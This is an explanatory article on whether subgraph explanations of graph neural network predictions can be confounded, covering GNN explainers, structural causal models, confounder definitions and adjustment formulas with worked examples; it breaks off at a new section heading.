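# Confounding in subgraph explanations of neural network predictions

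## Subgraph explanations and the causal claim they invite

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). Chemists use GNNs to predict whether a molecule is toxic. Researchers who develop GNNs often test them on citation networks, where each node is a paper and the task is to predict the paper's field. Predictions are hard to trace because they depend on many nodes at once, so explanation tools usually explain a prediction with a subgraph, a handful of nodes and edges that are enough to produce the prediction or whose removal changes it. People also look for causes by removing something and observing what happens, so readers easily assume that the removed part caused the prediction. Confounding is one reason this assumption may be wrong. A confounder is a common cause of a supposed cause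 and its outcome, and it makes the association between them differ from the effect of one on the other.

Cora, a standard test set for GNNs, is a network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, joined by 5,429 citation links. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to turn explanations of predictions on such networks into plain English, and *GraphXAIN* (2024) reprints some of the results for Cora. In one of them, a paper labelled node 0 is linked to node 4, a paper in the class for case-based reasoning. According to the generated text, deleting that link and rerunning the GNN changes the predicted class of node 0 to "Case_Based" because the deletion cuts node 0 off from the case-based influence. This seems backwards, since losing a case-based neighbour should make the case-based label less likely. Still, the prediction did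 change when the link was deleted, which raises the question of whether node 4 caused the original prediction.

### From messages to a prediction

Every node starts with a vector of features. In Cora the vector records which of 1,433 words the paper contains. The network then updates the vectors layer by layer, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, write layer $l$ as three steps:

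$$m_{ji}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_j^{(l-1)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{m_{ji}^{(l)} : v_j \in N(v_i)\}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\big(a_i^{(l)}, \theta^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v_i$ after layer $l$, $N(v_i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\theta^{(l)}$ is the set of weights fixed by training. Each neighbour $v_j$ sends a message, which in the simplest case is its own current vector. The aggregation step combines the incoming messages by taking their sum, average or maximum. The update step multiplies the result by the weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes the same three steps, except that its update also uses the node's own previous vector. After the last layer, a softmax function turns the vector of the target node (the node being classified)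 into a probability for each class.

In a GNN with $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ links, so nothing farther away can affect the prediction. The GNN that Liu and colleagues explained had two layers. The network's computation graph shows the calculation step by step, with each intermediate value as its own node.

For example, a toy network with one layer classifies papers as "Theory" or "other", and each paper carries a single number. The target paper has eight neighbours, four with the value 3 and four with the value −1. Each message is the neighbour's number, the aggregation takes the average, and the update applies the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ to the average $a$ to get the probability of "Theory". The average is $(4 \cdot 3 - 4 \cdot 1)/8 = 1$, so the probability is 0.73 and the network predicts "Theory".

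### Two measures on a small graph

Liu and colleagues explain the prediction for a node $v_i$ with a pair of graphs. The explanation subgraph $G_i$ is a small part of the full graph $G$, with at most $C$ nodes, including $v_i$, and no cycles. Cycles are excluded because they permit circular reasons, such as "Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, who is one because he cited Alice." The counterfactual subgraph $\tilde G_i$ is made by removing some part $\Delta$ from $G_i$ while keeping $v_i$.

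Running the network on $G$, $G_i$ and $\tilde G_i$ gives three class distributions for the target, $y_i$, $y_i'$ and $\tilde y_i'$. The first measure is faithfulness, the degree to which the small graph reproduces the original prediction:

$$\nu(G_i) = -\big(\mathrm{KL}(y_i \,\|\, y_i') + \mathrm{KL}(y_i' \,\|\, y_i)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. It depends on the order of its arguments, so the formula adds both orders. Faithfulness is therefore at most 0, and 0 means a perfect copy. The other measure, counterfactual relevance, is the change in faithfulness per removed element:

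$$\mu(G_i, \tilde G_i) = \frac{\nu(G_i) - \nu(\tilde G_i)}{|\Delta|}$$

Dividing by the size of $\Delta$ favours small removals and discourages the trivial counterfactual that removes everything except the target. The optimisation uses the absolute value $|\mu|$ and does not strictly require the predicted class to flip, although Liu and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as removals that flip it.

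Neither measure involves deleting anything from the full graph, so neither shows what such a deletion would do. In the toy network, suppose the explanation subgraph consists of the target, one neighbour with the value 3 and one with −1. The average is again 1 and the probability again 0.73, so the explanation is perfectly faithful, with $\nu = 0$. Removing the neighbour with the value 3 from the subgraph lowers the average to −1 and the probability of "Theory" to 0.27, which flips the label. With natural logarithms, the relevance is 0.92. Deleting the same neighbour from the full graph, however, leaves seven, with an average of $5/7$ and a probability of 0.67. The label doesn't change, and the divergence from the original prediction is only 0.017. A reader who concluded that the network would have predicted "other" without that paper would be wrong, even though both scores look excellent.

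Liu and colleagues are careful on this point in one sentence of their definition, which says that a large $|\mu|$ makes the removed part a likely cause of $y_i'$, the prediction on the small subgraph. The prediction the user asked about, $y_i$, is only the reference value. Another odd consequence is that $\mu$ can be zero even when the label flips. If the full graph gives a probability of 0.5, the explanation 0.8 and the counterfactual 0.2, both small graphs are equally far from the reference value. High faithfulness rules such cases out, so it makes sense to ask for both scores.

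Their search method, GNN-MOExp, does this by enumerating subgraphs. It starts from the target alone and adds one adjacent edge at a time, depth first, staying within the reach of the network's layers and following a fixed edge order so that no subgraph comes up twice. It runs the network on each candidate and treats the smaller graphs along the same branch of the search as possible counterfactuals. Then it ranks all pairs by faithfulness and, separately, by relevance, and picks the pair with the lowest sum of ranks. No other pair does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The method needs only the network's outputs, and with small subgraphs (at most four nodes in the main experiments) it averaged no more than three seconds per node on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation network.

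### Other explainers of the time

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a mask over the edges that maximises the probability of the predicted class when the network runs only on what the mask retains. In the toy network, it would favour neighbours with the value 3, which raise the probability to 0.95, whereas a mixture that reproduces 0.73 would score higher on faithfulness. This difference in aims may partly explain why GNNExplainer did poorly when Liu and colleagues compared methods on Cora. Its average faithfulness was −0.213, slightly worse than the −0.196 of randomly weighted edges, compared with −0.049 for GNN-MOExp. Ying and colleagues also remark that a node is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the probability of the prediction, but their objective does not search for such nodes.

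*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2022) starts from that removal. It deletes edges until the prediction changes and keeps the smallest set of deletions it has found. On three synthetic data sets, it needed fewer than three deletions on average. It works on the target's whole neighbourhood, so in the toy network it would have to delete three of the four links to neighbours with the value 3 before the label changed.

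*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) presents CF², a method that looks for a subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary. A subgraph is sufficient if the network returns the same label when it runs on the subgraph alone, and necessary if the label changes when the subgraph is removed from the full graph. On a set of molecules, GNNExplainer's subgraphs were sufficient in 97% of cases and necessary in 72%. Removing CF-GNNExplainer's subgraph changed the label in 96% of cases, but the subgraph alone reproduced the label in only 7%, so a subgraph whose removal changes a prediction may fall far short of a full account of why the network made it.

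Newer methods also change node features, as Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei did in *COMBINEX* (2025), or add edges, as in *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026). Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, found no method that did best on every criterion. On Cora, CF-GNNExplainer changed the label of every node they tried, with two or three deletions, but the probability of the original class fell by only 0.137 on average, so a label can change even when the underlying shift is modest.

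### Three claims about a cause

Liu and colleagues warned users that the part removed in a counterfactual is not "the" cause of the prediction. They wrote the GNN as a set of structural equations, one for each intermediate value, and argued from these that a subgraph explanation can contain confounders. For example, the target's own input features feed both a neighbour's intermediate vector and the final output. They also had a practical reason for the warning, because people in their user study tended to accept a high-relevance removal as the cause.

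Elsewhere they caution that the removed part may not be "the only or the true cause", which are two separate problems. The toy network has four interchangeable neighbours with the value 3, so none of them is the only cause of the label, even without a confounder. Whether the removed part is a true cause depends on what is meant by "cause", and an explanation like the one for node 0 can be read as at least three different causal claims.

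The most modest claim is that, with these weights and this input, deleting the link changes the network's output. Anyone who can run the network can check this by repeating the deletion, without knowing how papers come to cite each other. The claim must specify the graph, because in the toy network deleting the link changes the output for the three-node explanation but not for the full neighbourhood.

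A reader may instead infer a pattern in the network's behaviour over natural data, for example that papers with a link to node 4 tend to get a certain label. This can be true even when the claim about the run is false. Suppose a GNN ignores links to a famous source and classifies papers by their vocabulary. If most papers that cite the source use theoretical vocabulary, most of them will get the label "Theory", even though deleting the citation would not change the label.

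Researchers have argued over the same gap in feature attribution, which divides a prediction into contributions from its inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that neither goal is right in general, because one worked better for a credit-risk model and the other for a problem of biological discovery. Methods that are true to the model routinely evaluate combinations of features that never arise in practice, a drawback described in *ExplainerPFN* (2026). Edge deletion is true to the model in this sense, because it changes the input and records the output whether or not such a graph would ever occur. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of the popular attribution methods instead compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and these become causal only under assumptions that researchers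 rarely state.

The boldest claim is about the world, namely that the paper would have belonged to another field if it had not cited node 4. Hardly anyone would believe this when it is stated outright, since authors normally choose their subject before they compile their references. The mistake is easier to make with loans. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the decision will try to work out what she should do, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out, and for a complex model her interpretation may be invalid. For instance, her other features may change while she acts on the advice, and the explanation may no longer hold. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) attributes the problem to which outcome is being studied. Causal inference estimates effects on a real outcome, while a counterfactual explanation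 concerns the predicted one, and the correlations a model learned in training are not guaranteed to match the processes that produce the real outcome.

Even for molecules, where a causal claim about the world looks safest, support for that claim has to come from something other than the explainer. In their opening example, Tan and colleagues say the nitrobenzene structure causes a molecule to be mutagenic, and CF² largely recovers that structure. But they tested this on a filtered data set. They kept 448 mutagens that contain the structure and 1,853 non-mutagens that lack it, and left out the 1,953 mutagens without it and the 83 non-mutagens with it. On the remaining molecules, a network could reach perfect accuracy by detecting nitrobenzene alone. An explainer that highlights nitrobenzene has therefore probably found what the network uses. That is a success, but it is not evidence about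 the 1,953 excluded mutagens, whose effect must have another cause.

Liu and colleagues point to a confounder inside the computation graph of a single run, where someone deletes a link by hand and runs the network again. Confounding clearly threatens claims about natural data and the world when they rest on correlations in a data set, but it is much less obvious that it can affect a claim about a single run.

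## Structural equations, interventions and confounders

Whether a single run of a network can be confounded depends on the definition of a confounder. Liu and colleagues argued from structural equations, so the definition has to come from the theory of structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM has one equation per variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term. The barometer is a simple, undisputed example for the theory. A low reading is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down cannot start one.

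Suppose that air pressure is low on half of all days. Storms follow low pressure with probability 0.8 and high pressure with probability 0.1, and the barometer reads correctly 90% of the time. In 1,000 days one would expect these counts:

| Pressure | Reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 450 | 360 |
| low | high | 50 | 40 |
| high | low | 50 | 5 |
| high | high | 450 | 45 |

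Storms come on 365 of the 500 days with a low reading and on 85 of the 500 days with a high one, so the probability of a storm is 0.73 after a low reading and 0.17 after a high one. A sailor who checks the barometer before leaving harbour is right to rely on that difference. But if someone forces the needle to low or high, the probability of a storm is 0.45 either way. Here it is obvious that the needle has no effect on storms. An SCM lets us derive the 0.45 from stated assumptions, which helps when the effect of an intervention is less obvious.

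### Equations, background terms and a graph

Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, define an SCM as four things together: the variables $V$ that the model explains, the background variables $U$ that it leaves unexplained, a function for each variable in $V$, and a probability distribution over $U$. Each equation has the form

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, U_i)$$

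where $\mathrm{pa}_i$, the "parents" of $V_i$, are its direct causes among the other variables. All the randomness comes from the background terms. Once their values are fixed, the equations determine everything else.

For the barometer, let $L$ be 1 when the pressure is low, $B$ be 1 when the reading is low, and $S$ be 1 when there is a storm. Let $U_L$, $U_B$ and $U_S$ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Then

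$$L = 1 \text{ if } U_L < 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$B = L \text{ if } U_B < 0.9, \text{ otherwise } 1 - L$$

$$S = 1 \text{ if } U_S < 0.1 + 0.7L, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The graph of an SCM has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps determine, here $L \rightarrow B$ and $L \rightarrow S$. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the substantive assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an effect of some size while a missing arrow rules it out. In this model, the missing arrow from $B$ to $S$ means that the needle does not affect the weather. The graph usually has no cycles, although equations with feedback are possible.

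Authors differ on whether the background terms must be independent of each other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that "SCM" can refer to models with or without this assumption, and warn that the assumption is much stronger than it looks. It affects how a model represents a hidden common cause. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires a background factor that influences two or more variables to be included as a variable of its own, even if nobody can measure it. Parafita and Vitrià (2020), in *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs*, keep such factors on a separate list of latent confounders. Researchers who leave such a factor out of the graph conventionally mark the omission with a two-headed arrow.

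### Why a structural equation is not a regression

The geneticist Sewall Wright wrote the first equations of this kind in the 1920s. In an example that Pearl uses to explain them, $x$ is the severity of a disease, $y$ is the severity of a symptom, and

$$y = \beta x + u_Y$$

Wright called $\beta$ a path coefficient. One can rearrange the equation into $x = (y - u_Y)/\beta$, as if the symptom produced the disease, so Wright added a diagram with an arrow from $x$ to $y$ to show the causal direction.

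In the 1940s, the economist Trygve Haavelmo applied equations of this sort to policy. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits him as the first to see that economic models could guide policy. According to *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, he also separated the definition of a causal effect from the question of whether it can be worked out from the available data, now called identification. The two are still easy to confuse. He defined a causal effect using a hypothetical model in which some inputs vary while the others stay fixed. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold represented an intervention by deleting an equation from the model. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined these ideas with graphs and dropped the requirement that the equations be linear, so an effect no longer had to be a coefficient.

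Structural equations look like regression equations, but, as Wang and colleagues explain, they also define what would happen if someone removed or replaced one of them. The error term in a structural equation, called a background term, stands for real factors, such as genes or income, that may well be correlated with the supposed cause, whereas a regression residual is uncorrelated with the predictors by construction.

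Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.3 in Wright's equation, that $x$ and $y$ both have variance 1, and that the background factors behind them have a covariance of 0.4. A regression of $y$ on $x$ then has a slope of $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. This slope is correct for predicting the symptom in a new patient from the same population, but a treatment that lowers the severity of the disease by one unit would lower the symptom by only 0.3. More data would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise without bringing it closer to 0.3.

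### Setting a variable

An intervention, written $do(x)$, sets a variable to $x$ by replacing its equation, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The other equations stay as they were. To force a low reading, one deletes the equation for $B$ and writes $B = 1$. The equations for pressure and storms don't contain $B$, so nothing happens to them, and

$$P(S = 1 \mid do(B = 1)) = 0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.45$$

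Forcing a high reading gives the same sum. Forcing the pressure itself would change the probability of a storm, to 0.8 under $do(L = 1)$ and 0.1 under $do(L = 0)$.

The same operation can be written compactly using probabilities. If the background terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, here $P(l)\,P(b \mid l)\,P(s \mid l)$. An intervention on $B$ deletes the factor $P(b \mid l)$ and leaves $P(l)\,P(s \mid l)$. James Robins published this rule in 1986, and other researchers later rediscovered it under other names.

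All of this assumes that replacing one equation leaves the others intact, which is called autonomy or modularity. This assumption can fail, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a treatment that changes how patients behave or report their symptoms, so that the outcome follows a different equation once doctors intervene. The notation does not rule this out, so whoever writes the model has to judge whether the intervention changes only the equation for its target variable.

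### What would have happened on a particular day

An intervention on the model gives a forecast for days in general, whereas a counterfactual is about one day whose outcome is already known. For example, if the barometer read low this morning and a storm came, the counterfactual question is whether the storm would have come if the barometer had read high.

To answer this, we first infer the background terms from what happened. Of the 365 days with a low reading and a storm, 360 have low pressure, so the pressure was probably low. Whatever the pressure was, $U_S$ was small enough for a storm. We then replace the equation for the reading with $B = 0$ and recompute the storm from its equation, using the inferred background terms. That equation doesn't contain $B$, so the storm still occurs with probability 1. The probability of a storm is 0.17 after an observed high reading, 0.45 after a forced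 one, and 1 on this day had the reading been high.

These steps are often called abduction, action and prediction, and Gendron and colleagues put them into one formula. If $x'$ and $y'$ are what actually happened, and $x$ is the hypothetical value, then

$$P(y \mid do(x), x', y') = \sum_u P(y \mid do(x), u)\, P(u \mid x', y')$$

With $\beta = 2$ in Wright's linear equation, a patient with $x = 1$ and $y = 5$ must have $u_Y = 3$. If $x$ had been 4, $y$ would have been $2 \cdot 4 + 3 = 11$.

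The two questions can have different answers, as in a bet that Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As an intervention, guessing tails has no higher expected payoff than guessing heads. But given that the coin landed tails, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

Counterfactuals also require more knowledge than interventions do. Suppose there was a storm on a day with low pressure. Would there have been a storm at high pressure? In the equations above, a storm comes at low pressure when $U_S$ is below 0.8 and at high pressure when it is below 0.1, so the probability is $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$. If a storm instead came at high pressure when $U_S$ was *above* 0.9, that probability would be 0. Storms would still have probability 0.8 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure, so no weather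 data or experiment could distinguish the two equations. The difficulty disappears only when the equations themselves are known, as they are for a computer program.

Counterfactual explanations of predictions often use "counterfactual" in a looser sense. Parafita and Vitrià object that many of these explanations ignore how changing one input would affect the others. They hold that a true counterfactual must account for those effects.

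### Confounders, mediators, colliders and effect modifiers

In the graph, an association between two variables can travel along any path between them, whichever way the arrows point. What matters is whether the path is open. A path is open by default if no two arrows on it meet head to head, and holding one of its middle variables fixed blocks it. Air pressure is the middle variable here:

$$\text{reading} \leftarrow \text{pressure} \rightarrow \text{storm}$$

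Pressure is a confounder of the reading and the storm because it is a common cause of both. The path from the reading through pressure to the storm is a back-door path, which means it starts with an arrow *into* the supposed cause. An open back-door path makes the association differ from the effect. No path follows the arrows from the reading to the storm, so the entire difference between 0.73 and 0.17 comes from the back-door path. Among days with the same pressure, the reading is unrelated to storms.

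A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome, as a storm does when low pressure leads to flooding in a harbour:

$$\text{pressure} \rightarrow \text{storm} \rightarrow \text{flood}$$

Suppose the harbour floods with probability 0.6 in a storm and 0.02 otherwise. Low pressure then raises the probability of a flood from 0.078 to 0.484. If an analyst compares only stormy days, the probability is 0.6 whatever the pressure, and the effect of pressure seems to vanish. The storm is a mediator, so holding it fixed removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure, whereas holding a confounder fixed would remove a distortion.

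A collider is a variable with two causes on a path. The barometer reading is one, since it depends on the pressure and on whether the instrument is at fault that day:

$$\text{pressure} \rightarrow \text{reading} \leftarrow \text{fault}$$

This path is blocked by default, but holding the collider fixed *opens* it. Over all days, a fault gives no information about the pressure. Among days with a low reading, the pressure was low on 90%, but if the instrument was at fault, the pressure was certainly high. Looking only at days with a certain value of the common effect has made its two independent causes dependent. Holding fixed something that the collider causes, such as a log entry copied from the barometer, has a similar though usually weaker effect.

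An effect modifier changes the size of an effect. Suppose that a sea wall cuts the probability of a flood in a storm from 0.6 to 0.1 and leaves it at 0.02 on other days:

$$\text{storm} \rightarrow \text{flood} \leftarrow \text{sea wall}$$

A storm raises the probability of flooding by 0.58 without a wall and by 0.08 with one. If half of all harbours have walls, and walls are unrelated to where storms strike, the average effect is 0.33, and a simple comparison of stormy and calm days gives the same figure. Ignoring the wall hides a large difference between harbours but does not bias the average. The arrows alone don't show that the wall is a modifier, because they would be the same if the effects of walls and storms simply added together. A variable can be both a modifier and a confounder. If towns build walls where storms are frequent, the wall also lies on an open back-door path.

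The literature on GNNs does not always use these terms precisely. In *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality*, Jiang, Liu and Xiong (2023) list the confounder, the mediator and the collider and write that each could lead to a spurious correlation between the two outer variables. This is misleading for a mediator, because the correlation between pressure and flooding reflects an indirect effect of pressure. A collider produces no correlation until someone selects on it or adjusts for it.

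### Why simpler definitions of a confounder fail

Pearl argues that confounders cannot be defined from data alone, because a mediator can have the same statistical associations as a confounder. Traditionally, a variable counted as a confounder if it was associated with the supposed cause and also with the outcome among cases where the cause had the same value, but a mediator can meet both conditions.

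The table of 1,000 days fits the graph in which pressure moves the needle, but it fits equally well a graph with that arrow reversed, $\text{reading} \rightarrow \text{pressure} \rightarrow \text{storm}$, in which the needle moves the pressure. Only knowledge of how barometers work rules out the second graph. If it were correct, pressure would be a mediator, and forcing a low reading would give a storm with probability 0.73.

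VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compared six definitions. They wanted a good definition to ensure that controlling for all the confounders is enough to remove the confounding, and that each confounder helps to remove or reduce it in at least some analysis. A set of variables is sufficient if controlling for it removes the confounding, and minimally sufficient if no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

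The traditional definition fails on a graph shaped like an M:

$$X \leftarrow C_1 \rightarrow C_3 \leftarrow C_2 \rightarrow Y$$

Here $C_3$ is associated with both $X$ and $Y$, so it qualifies. But $C_3$ is a collider, so it already blocks the only back-door path. Controlling for $C_3$ alone opens that path and introduces bias. For the same reason, Pearl warns against the common habit of adjusting for every available pre-treatment measurement.

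Many authors instead describe a confounder as a variable that blocks a back-door path. VanderWeele and Shpitser found a counterexample in which $C_1$ causes $X$, $Y$ and $C_2$, and $C_2$ also causes $X$. Adjusting for $C_2$ blocks the path $X \leftarrow C_2 \leftarrow C_1 \rightarrow Y$, but the path $X \leftarrow C_1 \rightarrow Y$ stays open. In their example, the true effect is 0.25 and the unadjusted estimate is 0.266. Adjusting for $C_2$ makes the estimate slightly worse, at 0.269. After adjusting for $C_1$, also adjusting for $C_2$ gives no further benefit.

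Another proposal defined a confounder as a variable that belongs to *every* minimally sufficient set, but this definition can leave no confounders where there is plainly confounding. In a digital barometer, pressure acts on a sensor and the sensor sets the display. Controlling for either the pressure or the sensor's signal blocks the back-door path, so neither variable belongs to every minimally sufficient set, and neither would be a confounder.

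As a rule of thumb, some researchers drop a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimate by less than 10%. VanderWeele and Shpitser constructed an example with a single common cause. The true probability of the outcome is 0.3 with treatment and 0.2 without, but the unadjusted data give 0.4 and 0.3. The difference is 0.1 either way, so adjustment doesn't change it, although both unadjusted probabilities are wrong.

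They recommend defining a confounder as a variable that the supposed cause does not affect and that belongs to *some* minimally sufficient set. This definition is a little broader than "common cause". The signal in the digital barometer counts as a confounder, even though it has no influence on storms, because controlling for it is enough to block the path from the display back to the pressure. In most examples, though, the confounder is the common cause.

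They suggest the name "surrogate confounder" for a variable that reduces the bias but can never remove it. Suppose nobody recorded the pressure, but a second barometer, also right 90% of the time, stood next to the first. Adjusting for its reading shrinks the apparent effect of the first barometer from 0.56 to 0.34. The true effect is zero, so a reader who assumed the adjustment had removed the confounding would be misled.

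### Two adjustment formulas

Adjustment is a way to compute $P(y \mid do(x))$ from data in which nobody intervened. Pearl gave conditions for two methods in his 1995 paper. A set $Z$ of measured variables satisfies the back-door criterion if no variable in $Z$ is an effect of $X$, direct or indirect, and if $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow into $X$. Then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z)$$

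For a low reading, one weights the storm probabilities of 0.8 at low pressure and 0.1 at high pressure by 0.5 each, the overall shares of low-pressure and high-pressure days, which gives 0.45. The ordinary conditional probability is biased only because it uses different weights, $P(z \mid x)$, the shares of low-pressure and high-pressure days among days with a low reading. These are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.73.

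The formula also requires every value of $X$ to occur at every value of $Z$. If the barometer were never wrong, no days would have a low reading and high pressure, so the data could not be used to estimate $P(y \mid x, z)$ for that combination. Without further assumptions, an analyst cannot adjust for a confounder that completely determines the supposed cause, even after measuring it perfectly.

If nobody has measured the confounder, a mediator may help. Pearl's illustration is smoking and lung cancer, with an unmeasured gene that might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. The mediator is the tar in the lungs:

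$$\text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{tar} \rightarrow \text{cancer}, \qquad \text{smoking} \leftarrow \text{gene} \rightarrow \text{cancer}$$

The front-door criterion has three conditions. The mediator $Z$ must lie on every path that runs along the arrows from $X$ to $Y$. There must be no open back-door path from $X$ to $Z$. And $X$ must block every back-door path from $Z$ to $Y$. If all of them hold, then

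$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\, P(x')$$

The inner sum gives the effect of tar on cancer, using a back-door adjustment for smoking. The outer sum combines this with the effect of smoking on tar, which is unconfounded.

In an invented example, half of all people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Cancer develops in 62% of smokers with tar, 42% of smokers without it, 38% of non-smokers with tar and 18% of non-smokers without it. In the raw data, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. Averaging over smoking status gives a cancer risk of 0.50 with tar and 0.30 without. Smoking therefore leads to a risk of $0.9 \cdot 0.50 + 0.1 \cdot 0.30 = 0.48$, and not smoking to a risk of 0.32.

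These numbers come from a model in which half of all people carry the gene, 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, and the risk of cancer is 0.1, plus 0.2 for tar, plus 0.4 for the gene. Computing the effect directly from that model also gives 0.48 and 0.32. The formula therefore gives the correct effect of 0.16 without any data on the gene, whereas the raw difference is 0.40.

The formula requires strong assumptions. If smoking also caused cancer by some route other than tar, or if the gene affected how much tar stays in the lungs, the answer would be wrong, and nothing in the calculation would show the error. The same is true when the formula is used on subgraphs, where someone has to argue that a suitable mediator exists.

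### When someone actually intervenes

Now suppose that someone flips a coin every morning and sets the needle to low or high accordingly. Of 500 days with a forced low reading, about 250 have low pressure and 250 have high pressure, so about $200 + 25 = 225$ have storms, a frequency of 0.45. The frequency is the same for the 500 days with a forced high reading. The experimenter can calculate it directly from the records, without adjusting for pressure or even knowing that pressure exists.

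Adjustment is unnecessary because the coin now sets the needle in place of the pressure, just as $do(x)$ replaces the barometer's equation in the model. The arrow from pressure to the needle is gone, so there is no back-door path to block. Wang and colleagues make the same point about randomised trials, where chance alone determines who gets the treatment.

Setting the needle by hand doesn't remove confounding if the choice of setting depends on the weather. An experimenter who sets the needle to low whenever the pressure is low, and to high otherwise, will record storms on 80% of the "low" days and 10% of the "high" days. The comparison is still confounded because pressure affects the needle through the experimenter's choice. Choosing the setting with a fair coin prevents this, but it doesn't protect against later mistakes, such as discarding days based on something that the needle and the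 weather both affected.

Even in a randomised experiment on the weather, each day happens only once, with the needle in one position, so nobody can observe the same day with the needle in the other. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is why trials usually report averages over many people. A computer program doesn't have this problem, because one can run it, change a single value and run it again with everything else the same. Both runs use the same case, so a common cause can't influence which cases are compared.

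## A neural network written as structural equations

A trained neural network is a computer program of this kind. Its structural equations are its code, so anyone who has the weights can compute counterfactual outputs instead of estimating them.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, used this fact to define the causal effect of an input. In a feedforward network, numbers move from one layer to the next without loops. Each unit gets one equation, and its parents are units in the layer before. A small example has two inputs, two hidden units and an output:

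$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2$$

The hidden units and the output have no background terms, because the same inputs always give the same result. Background factors act only on the inputs, which are the roots of the network's own graph. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the hidden units are 4 and 2 and the output is 8. Under $do(x_2 = 2)$ they become 5 and 1, and the output is 7. Under $do(h_2 = 0)$ with the original inputs, the output is 4.

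Substituting the hidden equations into the last one leaves a smaller SCM with only inputs and output:

$$y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + 2\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$$

It gives the same result for any intervention on an input, here 7 again for $do(x_2 = 2)$. We can no longer use it to answer questions about $h_2$.

### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the average causal effect of setting input $x_i$ to the value $\alpha$ as

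$$\mathrm{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \text{baseline}$$

The baseline is the average of the first term as $\alpha$ varies evenly between that input's lowest and highest values. The method assumes that inputs don't cause one another, though hidden common causes may make them correlated. Pixels fit this assumption fairly well. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, but painting over one doesn't change the others.

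Under this assumption, the other inputs keep their natural distribution after the intervention. The obvious way to get the average is to replace $x_i$ with $\alpha$ in every example in the data, run the network on each and average the outputs. That takes many runs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the average from the means and covariances of the inputs.

An average effect answers a different question from one about a single prediction, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own example shows. For the function $y = ab$, a rival method called Integrated Gradients compares an input with a reference point, here $a = b = 2$. It gives $a = 3$ a credit of about 3.5 when $b$ is 5 and about 51 when $b$ is 100. They call this misleading because $a$ has the same value both times. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. This makes $b$ an effect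 modifier, and someone who asks about a single prediction probably wants the credit to depend on it. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If $b$ has mean zero, the average causal effect of $a$ is zero at every value of $a$, although almost every individual output depends on $a$.

They also tried the method on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time. The first three numbers were all near 1 in one class and near −1 in the other, and the rest were noise. Integrated Gradients attributed importance to all three, while the average causal effect was positive for the first two and zero for the third. To check, they replaced one number at a time with noise around zero in a million sequences. This changed 1,956 predictions for the first number, 9 for the second, and none for the third. The third number made no difference to the predicted label while the other two were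 present, but all three carry the same signal, so the network might still use the third if the other two were missing.

Recurrent networks can also break the assumption about inputs. When a network forecasts an aircraft's path and takes each forecast as its next input, a change at one moment alters the later inputs. In that case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues rerun the rest of the sequence after the change.

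### When one input affects another

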